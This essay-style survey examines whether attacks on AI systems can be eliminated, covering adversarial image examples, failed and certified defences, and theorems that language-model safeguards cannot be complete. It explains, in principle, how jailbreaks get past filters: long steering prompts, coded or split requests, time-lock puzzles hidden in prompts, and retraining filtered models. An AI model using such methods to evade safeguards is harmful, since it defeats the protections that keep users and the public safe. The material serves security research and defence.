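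Plant operators don't have to defend against an enemy state. In 2007 the commission excluded aircraft attacks from the design-basis threat, relying on the government to prevent them, although it later required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner. The design-basis threat is therefore a threat model with legal force. It resembles a bounded guarantee, but it rests on exercises and engineering analysis rather than proof. Its limit may also reflect what operators can afford more than what attackers can do.

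British safety law sets a different stopping point, a risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a miner's death, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. The employer may refuse a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Suppose 100 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in an explosion, and a new valve would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. Over 20 years the valve would prevent 0.18 deaths on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000. The employer would probably have to buy the valve if it cost £500,000, even though that is more than the benefit, but not if it cost £20 million.

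This calculation requires the probability of an explosion, which is hard to estimate if someone may cause it deliberately. The FDA faces the same difficulty with medical devices. Engineers also can't decide by themselves how much risk people should accept. Dulac and colleagues call such questions "trans-scientific", Alvin Weinberg's term, because science can inform the answers but they also depend on moral and political judgements.

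Engineers using Leveson's STAMP approach start with the dangerous states a system must never enter, then work out what controls would keep it out of them. They don't have to list every fault or attack that might lead there. Dulac and colleagues use the example of a ship, which can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander shows why lists of faults can be inadequate. As the spacecraft came down, its legs unfolded and produced a false signal of landing. The software shut off the engines, as designed for a landing, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked as specified. It would have been better to start from the rule "the engines must not stop while the spacecraft is above the ground" and look for anything that might break it, including a false signal from an attacker.

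This method still depends on identifying the right dangerous states, which the designers of the HACMS vehicles did not always manage. It also works only as long as people maintain the controls. In 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Perrow recounts that a similar accident at the company's West Virginia plant put about 135 people in hospital the next year, and that the company then promised to store only the small amounts of toxic gas it needed. Storing less gas limits how much can escape, whether a valve breaks or a saboteur opens it. But Union Carbide soon went back to storing large quantities. In 2008, when the plant had a new owner, an explosion there killed two workers and threatened to release 4,000 gallons of methyl isocyanate.

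## Image classifiers: inevitability theorems, failed defences and certificates

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer, often so slightly that a person would not notice. The doctored medical scans described earlier are one kind. Researchers first demonstrated adversarial images in 2013, and most work since has used photographs of everyday objects. Researchers also agreed on a threat model precise enough for proving theorems and comparing defences, so image classifiers are a good test of whether anyone can eliminate one narrow kind of attack.

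### A change of 8 in 255

CIFAR-10, a widely used test set, contains photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as horses, ships and frogs. Each is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so a classifier receives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The standard rule lets an attacker change all of them, but none by more than 8. Another common rule limits the length of the whole change,

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

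where δᵢ is the change to the i-th number. This lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values a little. In both cases the attacker usually has a complete copy of the classifier.

The standard rule allows up to 17³⁰⁷² versions of each photograph, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, too many for a defender to check. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can search without checking them all by calculating the classifier's gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each number in the photograph would push the classifier towards a mistake. The attacker changes every number slightly in the direction that does so, then repeats the process.

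Suppose an attacker is permitted about 3,070 changes to an image, each of which moves the classifier's score by 0.001. Changes in random directions mostly cancel and typically move the score by about 0.06 in total, but if every change is in the harmful direction, the score moves by 3.07. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes one undefended classifier for comparison, which correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and none of the attacked ones.

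### Why errors may be close to everything

There is no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. One common explanation is that many small changes to the input add up. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed another, based on the geometry of spaces with many dimensions. If their explanation applied to photographs, every classifier that made even a few mistakes would be vulnerable.

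Half the surface of a globe lies within 30 degrees of the equator. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, 99% of the surface lies within 7 degrees of any equator you choose. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of the points on such a sphere. These errors would be as far as possible from the other points if they formed a cap around one pole. But so little of the surface is near the pole that a cap containing 1% of it reaches to within about 6 degrees of the equator, where nearly all the other points are.

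If μ is the share of the sphere that the classifier gets wrong and n is the number of dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability q. On a sphere of radius 1, the formula gives these distances:

| Share of points the classifier gets wrong | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
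|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.166 | 0.067 |
| 1 in a million | 0.213 | 0.086 |

All these distances are short, since two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the classifier's error rate by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance to the nearest error.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart two spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but an attack still found errors, on average only 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. Random testing can miss rare faults in aircraft software in the same way.

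A simpler network, given unlimited training data, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. So the theorem allows adversarial examples to be eliminated on the spheres, but only if the classifier makes almost no errors of any kind.

### Do the theorems apply to photographs?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar result for images. They scaled each of an image's n values to between 0 and 1, so that every possible image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Let U measure how concentrated a class of images is. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, and is higher if the images cluster. For every class to which the classifier assigns no more than half the cube, a random image is either misclassified already or within distance ε of an image that gets a different answer, with probability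 at least

1 − U·e^(−2πε²)/(2πε).

The result depends heavily on U. The standard rule for CIFAR-10 allows changes of length up to 1.74. If U is 1, a change of that length can fool the classifier on all but about one image in two billion. But if the images of horses are spread evenly over a region where each value covers only half its range, they fill 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube, and U is about 10⁹²⁵. The formula then gives a negative number, which is uninformative, until ε reaches about 18. A change that long could move every value by a third of its range, which anyone would see.

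Real photographs are probably even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is also weak for limits on how much each pixel can change, the kind the standard rule uses. They conclude that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the images, the attacker's strength and how we measure a change.

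Their experiments suggest that the complexity of the images affects how easily classifiers are fooled more than the number of pixels does. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits to 3,136 pixels, close to the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. Classifiers were still much easier to fool on the photographs than on the digits, even after being trained to resist attacks.

Gilmer and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the images and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a random image. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. A classifier with about the same error rate could therefore have been roughly five times as robust, so most of the real network's weakness had a cause other than geometry.

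However, images concentrated in a small part of the space of all possible images can still be vulnerable. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) considers images that lie on a thin surface within that space. A classifier can learn to label every point on the surface correctly but still make errors just off it, and an attacker can move an image off the surface in many directions.

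Human vision is another reason to doubt that the theorems apply to photographs at these small distances. The theorems cover every possible way of sorting images into classes, including a person's, so if they applied here, people would be as easy to fool as networks. People appear to be much harder to fool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that human perception doesn't follow the mathematical distances used in the theorems, so two changes of equal size by those measures can look very different to us.

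Adversarial images can fool people too. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which altered images fooled people who had little time to look. Images designed to fool hardened networks sometimes fooled people even when they had plenty of time. Researchers have never attacked people as thoroughly as they attack networks, because nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's visual system.

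Other theorems concern the resources needed for defence. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that training a robust classifier can require much more data than training an ordinary one and, in some settings, more computation.

### How defences failed

Many researchers tried to build defences without waiting for the theory. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at a leading conference that year, all of which were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier.

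Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, accidentally or deliberately. Standard attacks rely on the gradient to choose how to change the image, so they failed even though the classifier's errors were still there. Athalye and colleagues estimated the right changes by other means and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero for one defence whose designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible".

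The two that survived both used adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the right answers to the attacked images. In symbols, they choose the parameters θ to minimise

average over images x of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ) ],

where L measures how wrong the model is. Finding the true maximum is impractical, so they use the worst δ that their own attack can find. A weak attack produces a weak defence. One team combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding images and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved alone.

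They also objected to defences that only slow the attacker down, arguing that a classifier is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Someone attacking their own copy of a classifier can leave the attack running without setting off an alarm.

After 2018, researchers usually tested their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had been tested this way. They broke all thirteen, and most were no better than having no defence. Many of the original teams had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it properly to their own.

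Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to represent different ideas, not as a random sample. Even in a random sample, thirteen failures out of thirteen would be consistent with as many as one defence in five surviving. But a defence clearly has to be tested against an attacker who knows it and has designed an attack specifically for it. A designer who wants the defence to succeed may not be the best person to attack it.

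Tramèr and colleagues also argued that nobody could automate such attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this with language models working on their own. One system broke 75% of defences written as exercises but only 13% of those from real research. A stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Language models have improved a great deal since those results in early 2025, so automated attacks probably succeed more often now.

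### A guarantee with a radius

A proof of robustness can end this cycle for attacks within a stated limit. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get such a proof for a classifier of any size or design.

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, and has the classifier label them all. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies barely changes, so the vote can't change much.

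Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. No change shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. With only two labels this simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof for two labels looks for the worst possible classifier. Suppose it labels a share p_A of the noisy copies "cat", and an attacker then changes the image by δ. The attacker gains most if a flat boundary, at right angles to δ, separates all the "cat" copies from the rest, with the "cat" copies on the side that the attack moves away from. The share labelled "cat" then falls to

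Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Any other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least this share. "Cat" therefore keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A change of length 0.4 can't reduce the share below 68%, but a change longer than 0.64 might reduce it below half. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any longer change, some classifier with the same 90% share would give a different answer, so the share alone can't certify a larger radius.

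In practice the defender has to estimate p_A from a limited number of noisy copies. If 1,000 copies are all labelled "cat", the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 99.7%, which makes the radius 1.37. The rule works even against an attacker because the defender chooses the noise at random. Doubling the radius at the same noise level would take about 150 million copies, all labelled "cat".

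More noise also increases the radius, but makes the pictures harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the cost on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Noise (σ) | Certified radius | Correct on ordinary images | Correct and certified to that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 44% | 12% |

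One ordinary ImageNet classifier that Athalye and colleagues used was right on about 78% of images. Getting certificates for about half the images at a radius of 0.5 would lower that accuracy by roughly 11 percentage points. The certificates cover only small changes, since a radius of 1.0 is enough to change 1,000 pixels by 8 each, or one pixel by 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that certified radii are typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

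A certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same under changes to the image up to a certain size. A certified answer can still be wrong, as when a smoothed classifier labels a dog as a cat.

### Progress on the leaderboard

Most defences have no proof, so researchers need a common test. RobustBench uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, and lists a lower score if a tailored attack does better. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. The best scores for CIFAR-10 under the standard limit have risen as follows:

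| Year the defence was published | Best robust accuracy so far |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 73.71% |

A model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads the leaderboard. Another 2024 entry, which added a component to that model, scored 75.28% on the standard attacks but 73.10% under an attack adapted to it. In spring 2026 the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and in June *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the Bartoldson model first. On RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best score is 42.66%.

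Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. The leading robust model correctly classifies 93.68% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, while the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that the most robust model in each of four categories was 4 to 21 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model of its time. Some of the difference comes from robust models using older or weaker designs, but a gap usually remained when Bunzel compared models with matching designs.

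A perfect score on attacked images may be the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong. Assuming the three would classify all the other images correctly, their average score would be 90.46%. The team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object, and some looked like something else. If an attack turns a picture of a horse into a recognisable picture of a deer, "deer" becomes the right answer, but the classifier is marked wrong for giving it.

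The human figure is rough because all three people belonged to the research team and the attacks had targeted the model rather than them. Without the 727 images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so people are still well ahead.

### More than a decade on one narrow problem

Researchers have made classifiers much more resistant to this attack. It once succeeded on every image, and now the best model gets about 26% of attacked images wrong, including the 6% it gets wrong without any attack. That error rate is still too high for many purposes. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer and can try ten different photographs has about a 95% chance of getting it, assuming the results are independent.

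These gains also apply mainly to the attack researchers measured. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models under several kinds of limit on changes to the image, and the average worst-case gap was 23.5 points. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't have to stay within any of these limits.

Programmers had an exact rule to enforce against SQL injection, but nobody has an exact definition of "still looks like a horse". The limit of 8 in 255 is a substitute that a computer can check, and the 727 images show that it sometimes fails even on tiny photographs. Stopping every attack within the limit could therefore still leave the problem people care about unsolved.

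The lack of new records since 2024 could mean that the methods are near their limit or that researchers have moved on to other problems. Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence of a limit when they measured how accuracy improved with larger models and more data. They predicted that it would level off near 90%, about the same as their estimate of human accuracy. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the advanced chips available in 2024. That estimate assumes 2024 training methods, and none of the geometric theorems rules out a much better method for natural photographs.

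## Proofs that language-model safeguards cannot be complete

Several researchers have tried to prove that no safeguard on a language model can stop every jailbreak. Some of their proofs use probability or cryptography, and others extend much older arguments about what one program can determine about another. These proofs don't depend on distances between inputs, whereas the geometric theorems about images do.

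### Why no program can detect every virus

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Fred Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, proved that no detector can examine every possible program and always correctly decide whether it is a virus. Suppose somebody builds a perfect detector, D. Another programmer can then write a program V that runs D on V itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

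- If D reports that V is a virus, V does nothing, so it isn't a virus.
- If D reports that V is harmless, V infects other programs, so it is a virus.

D is wrong either way, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Alan Turing had used the same trick in the 1930s to prove that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, which Spring applied to software flaws, extends this to any behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program displays a certain password. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a program Q that runs P with its output hidden and then displays the password. Q displays the password only if P stops, so the tool could also tell us whether P stops. Turing proved that no tool can always do that, so this tool can't exist.

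Evans gives a similar proof for viruses in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*. His version of Q first runs P on a disposable copy of the computer's files, so that P can't infect the real ones, and then Q infects a real file.

### What undecidability leaves open

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. A program may still answer correctly for nearly every input that people care about, and it can make only one kind of mistake, such as false alarms. Evans points out that a detector that flags every program never misses a virus. A more useful checker accepts only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. Rust's compiler works this way, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite safe code. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent Rust from eliminating a class of memory errors.

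Defenders can also restrict what a suspicious program can do instead of predicting what it will do. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a system that watches programs and blocks malicious actions couldn't be perfect. The difficulty is defining "malicious" precisely enough to stop every attack without also stopping useful work.

The proofs also assume unlimited memory. On a real computer, a program that returns to exactly the same state will repeat itself forever, so in principle anyone could find out whether it stops by running it for as many steps as the computer has states. This is hopeless in practice, because a computer with just 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

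Fred Cohen noted that any particular virus can be detected, but every detector has some virus that gets past it. He expected viruses and defences to keep evolving in response to each other, and thought the outcome was unclear in all but the simplest cases.

### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a mixture of two writers, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The probability that the model produces a given text is

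P(text) = αP₋(text) + (1 − α)P₊(text),

where P₋ is the bad writer, P₊ is the good one, and α is the bad writer's weight before the user has typed anything. Safety training makes α small.

In the proof, a prompt changes the weights of the model's two writers in the same way that reading an anonymous manuscript changes the odds of who wrote it. Suppose a publisher receives such a manuscript. Only one manuscript in a million is by a certain novelist, but she is ten times as likely as anyone else to write each sentence in this one. After six sentences, the odds that she wrote it are about even, and after nine they are about 1,000 to 1.

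Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the bad writer's average score is at most γ, a negative number. If each sentence of a prompt can multiply the odds in favour of the bad writer by about e^β, then some prompt of

(1/β)(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences brings the model's average score below γ + ε. Longer prompts allow a smaller ε, so the bad behaviour becomes more reliable. With β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives these lengths, rounded up:

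| Bad writer's initial weight | Prompt length that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 sentences |
| 1 in a billion | 6 sentences |
| 1 in a billion billion | 10 sentences |

The length of the prompt an attacker needs depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad writer a billion times rarer adds only about four sentences. Some other defences also add little. For example, if the developer generates 1,000 replies and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs between one and two more sentences.

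Safety training might make the attack easier. In tests on Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, β was about five times as high for the safety-trained version as for the original. If training cut α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion but raised β from 1 to 5, 6 sentences would be enough for the attack, down from 13. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training generally has this effect, but they don't prove it.

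They also tested the theorem's main prediction on Llama 2, with a copy retrained to behave badly standing in for the bad writer. The safety-trained model changed its behaviour after about three sentences, and a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the behaviours were fairly mild, such as being disagreeable.

The proof requires the bad writer to keep behaving badly after every possible prompt and to remain distinguishable from the good one. The common summary of the theorem, "any behaviour with a non-zero probability can be triggered", omits these conditions. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of writing something harmful in each sentence, whatever the prompt, no prompt could make harmful sentences more likely. Real models respond strongly to their prompts, so they are not much like this example. Whether they contain a bad writer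 that meets the proof's conditions for a particular danger is an empirical question, and Wolf and colleagues call for more research on it.

### Harmful knowledge in harmless pieces

In *Position*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) studied filters that are separate from the model and decide whether each piece of text may pass. Models can write programs, so by Rice's theorem, a filter that has to block every harmful program faces an undecidable problem. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to texts of limited length, and add two arguments that do.

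One proof, by Glukhov and colleagues, concerns a filter that sees only the model's answers. It assumes that the model can write in any code the user might know, and that the filter doesn't know the code. Every harmless text could then be the coded form of a forbidden one, just as QXB could mean YES or NAY to an eavesdropper without the key, so the filter has to block everything or allow everything. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result doesn't cover a filter that checks the user's messages together with the answers.

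The other argument concerns answers that are harmful only in combination. If w is a forbidden text, a user may be able to build it from permitted pieces e₁ to eₙ:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ),

where S is the structure that fits them together. Suppose the bookshop's assistant must not reveal the murderer in a detective novel but may discuss the sequel. A customer asks, in eight separate conversations, whether each of the eight suspects appears in the sequel. Seven do. The customer has read that the sequel takes place while the murderer is in prison, and now knows who did it. A filter that checks one answer at a time would pass all eight.

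In the worst case, two different permitted answers are enough to convey any message, as dots and dashes are enough for a telegram. To prevent this, an output filter would have to allow only the same answer to every prompt.

The argument's weakest premise is that the user already knows the structure. If our customer hadn't known about the prison, the eight answers would have told her very little. Similarly, a model that can print every letter of the alphabet doesn't reveal a secret, because the user must already know the secret to put the letters in the right order. The argument is most worrying when the pieces are hard to obtain but easy to assemble. Glukhov and colleagues think people will have to assess the practical risk case by case.

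A filter that checked all eight conversations together might detect the pattern, but a user can divide the questions among several accounts or among models from different companies.

### When the filter is faster than the model

Developers usually make a filter much smaller than the model it protects, because a large filter adds cost and delay. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker can use this difference in size to get past the filter, assuming that some well-studied cryptography is secure.

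The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. A tiny example is to start with 2 and square it ten times, each time dividing by 77 and keeping only the remainder. Someone who knows only 77 has to go through the steps in order: 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16. The person who set the puzzle knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut using (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), which is 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers with hundreds of digits. Cryptographers believe that nobody can take the shortcut without knowing the factors, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before.

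In the proof, a harmful prompt can't be told apart from an ordinary one without solving a puzzle that takes longer than the filter has. If a fast filter could tell them apart, it could be used to solve the puzzle faster, which the team assumes is impossible. So the filter must either let some harmful prompts through or block some ordinary ones. The team proved a related result for filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

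The theorem's main limitation is that Ball and colleagues proved only that there is a model no fast filter can protect, not that every model has this weakness. They designed that model to solve the puzzles and obey what it finds. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem by applying it to every system that relies on filters.

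Ball and colleagues reply that a filter built without access to a model's internals must work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. They also tested two small filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. The filters missed 34% and 79% of them, and up to 88% and 92% after the team disguised the prompts in ways inspired by the theory. This suggests that the theorem describes a real weakness, at least of small filters. A developer with access to the model's internals could argue that their model differs from the one in the proof, but would need evidence.

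Ball and colleagues' theorem about output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It concerns harm that nobody can recognise until much later, as when a business plan subtly leads a company to exclude certain clients. The theorem allows the measure of harm to be chosen along with the model, which weakens the result considerably. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

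### NIST's proof about guardrails

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent, finite list of axioms can prove every truth of arithmetic. NIST, where Vassilev is a scientist, publicised the proof in June 2026 after the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it.

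Vassilev uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which resembles an old riddle about "the smallest whole number that nobody can describe in fewer than twenty words". That phrase uses thirteen words to describe a number that supposedly needs at least twenty.

For any fixed n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true for all but finitely many prompts x, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this statement for some x. A program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one that the checker accepted, and output the x in that proof. The program would need a fixed set of instructions, perhaps 10,000 bits, plus about log₂ n bits to write down n. If n is a million, a program of about 10,020 bits would output x, which contradicts the verified statement that every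 such program is longer than a million bits. The checker therefore can't verify the statement for any prompt, although it is true for infinitely many.

Vassilev's conclusion that some prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system doesn't follow from the theorem. The statement that the checker can't verify concerns program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, and a guardrail can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that outputs it. For example, nobody can jailbreak a system whose guardrail allows only 100 approved questions with safe answers, even though the theorem applies to its checker too. Vassilev would need a further argument to connect program length with harm.

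Vassilev's second version, for prompts of limited length, has another gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every harmful prompt. He counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker can't verify the statement, but a sound checker should never verify a false statement.

Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He notes that language is very ambiguous, so a question about how people break banks' encryption might come from a historian, a student or a thief. A finite list of rules is therefore likely to miss some attacks. He recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. These steps harden the system, and their aim, he told NIST, is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed what attackers can afford.

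### A prompt that exists but nobody can find

A proof that a successful attack exists shows that attacks cannot be completely eliminated, but it doesn't show that anybody can find that attack. Banks use combination locks even though every lock has a combination that opens it, because a thief may not find it in time. Similarly, one of the possible keys to a 128-bit cipher certainly works, but trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take about 10 billion billion years.

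If a fraction s of an attacker's attempts succeed and each attempt costs c, a success costs c/s on average. At one cent an attempt, that is $10 if one attempt in 1,000 works and $10 billion if one in a trillion does. The theorems don't give a value of s for any real system, so researchers have to measure how much effort jailbreaks take.

Vassilev accepts this point, writing that his proof gives attackers no method of attack and so leaves defenders room to harden their systems. NIST's announcement describes breaking a model's rules as "just a matter of finding" the right prompt, but the search could take anywhere from a minute to longer than the age of the universe.

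Wolf and colleagues have a stronger reply, because they also proved that most prompts drawn from the bad writer succeed if they are long enough, provided that the evidence each sentence gives doesn't vary too much. With favourable values from the range they measured for Llama models, five sentences would be enough nine times out of ten. An attacker doesn't have direct access to the bad writer, but a retrained copy worked as a substitute in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Llama 2's weights are public, so anyone can make such a copy. Someone attacking a closed model would have to hope that a substitute made from a different model worked too.

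Glukhov and colleagues concede that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases. But they think attackers could reliably encode harmful content or split it into harmless pieces, since neither method requires searching for a rare input. In Ball and colleagues' theorem, harmful prompts are quick to produce, so anyone running a model like the one in the proof cannot rely on those prompts being hard to find.

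### Limits on length and attempts

Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that "limited prompt lengths may serve as guardrails in theory". But if a developer limited prompts to 20 sentences, with β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem would still guarantee a successful prompt unless the bad writer's initial weight were below about 1 in 10⁴¹. Even below that weight, a prompt within the limit might work, because the formula gives a sufficient length, not the minimum. The limit would also stop people from asking the model to summarise a report.

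Wolf and colleagues prove that even when each message is limited in length, an attacker succeeds if the conversation is long enough. The attacker has to type more in total than in a single long prompt, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the text the model continues and makes further good behaviour more likely.

Limiting the number of attempts may help more. Sending a text of 1,000 characters one bit at a time, at eight bits a character, takes 8,000 answers, which a company could easily notice. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and the company bans an account after 20 attempts, each account has about a 0.2% chance of success. An attacker with 500 accounts still has a 63% chance, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the company can recognise the same person behind different accounts. The company cannot limit attempts on an open-weight model, because attackers run it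 on their own computers.

### A filter as powerful as the model

The input-filter theorem of Ball and colleagues applies only if the filter is significantly faster than the model. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the same puzzles and read the hidden request, but running it would double the cost of each answer. If the model costs 1 cent per answer, the total would rise to 2 cents, compared with 1.01 cents for a filter that needs 1% of the model's computation. The user would also wait about twice as long if the larger filter had to finish before the model started.

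Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must devote at least as many resources to safety as to capability, and that whoever builds the filter needs access to the model's internals. A model has to recover a hidden request before it can act on it, so checking its internal activity then might find what an outside filter missed. Wolf and colleagues also recommend methods that control a model's internal activity while it runs. Glukhov and colleagues are more doubtful, because such methods rely on machine learning and it would be hard to guarantee that they work.

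A powerful filter that the theorem doesn't cover may still be insecure. It could make mistakes, and if it is itself a language model, it may have a bad writer of its own. It would also let through the bookshop's eight harmless answers if it checked them one at a time.

### Removing the knowledge

Nobody can extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, so developers can try to filter dangerous material out of the training data. This undermines the premise that Wolf and colleagues need. A model that has never learned a secret formula could produce it only by luck, and has no bad writer that would produce it reliably. Even so, α may never be exactly zero, because language models typically give every possible text a probability above zero.

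Quanta Magazine calls retraining a model on carefully chosen data "challenging, at best", because modern models learn from almost the whole internet. But the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* (2025) reports encouraging results from researchers at Oxford, the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They filtered potentially harmful knowledge from the training data of language models, and the models then resisted attempts to retrain them for harm. Stephen Casper, one of the AISI researchers, said the resulting model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities".

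AISI's later work on biological models was less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and tested models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at three tasks involving viral proteins, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but largely preserved their performance on other proteins. The loss occurred mainly on viruses that infect humans and was greater for larger models.

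The team then retrained the filtered models on sequences from the missing virus families, which restored the lost performance. Larger models cost more to restore, but even the largest needed only about $80 of computing.

This doesn't contradict the Oxford result, because the two studies used different kinds of model and retraining. But it shows that we can't assume models will resist retraining. This matters for policy because, as AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes, developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason to release a model's weights. Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, and several research partners report that harmful knowledge may also persist inside filtered biological models, where common techniques can recover it.

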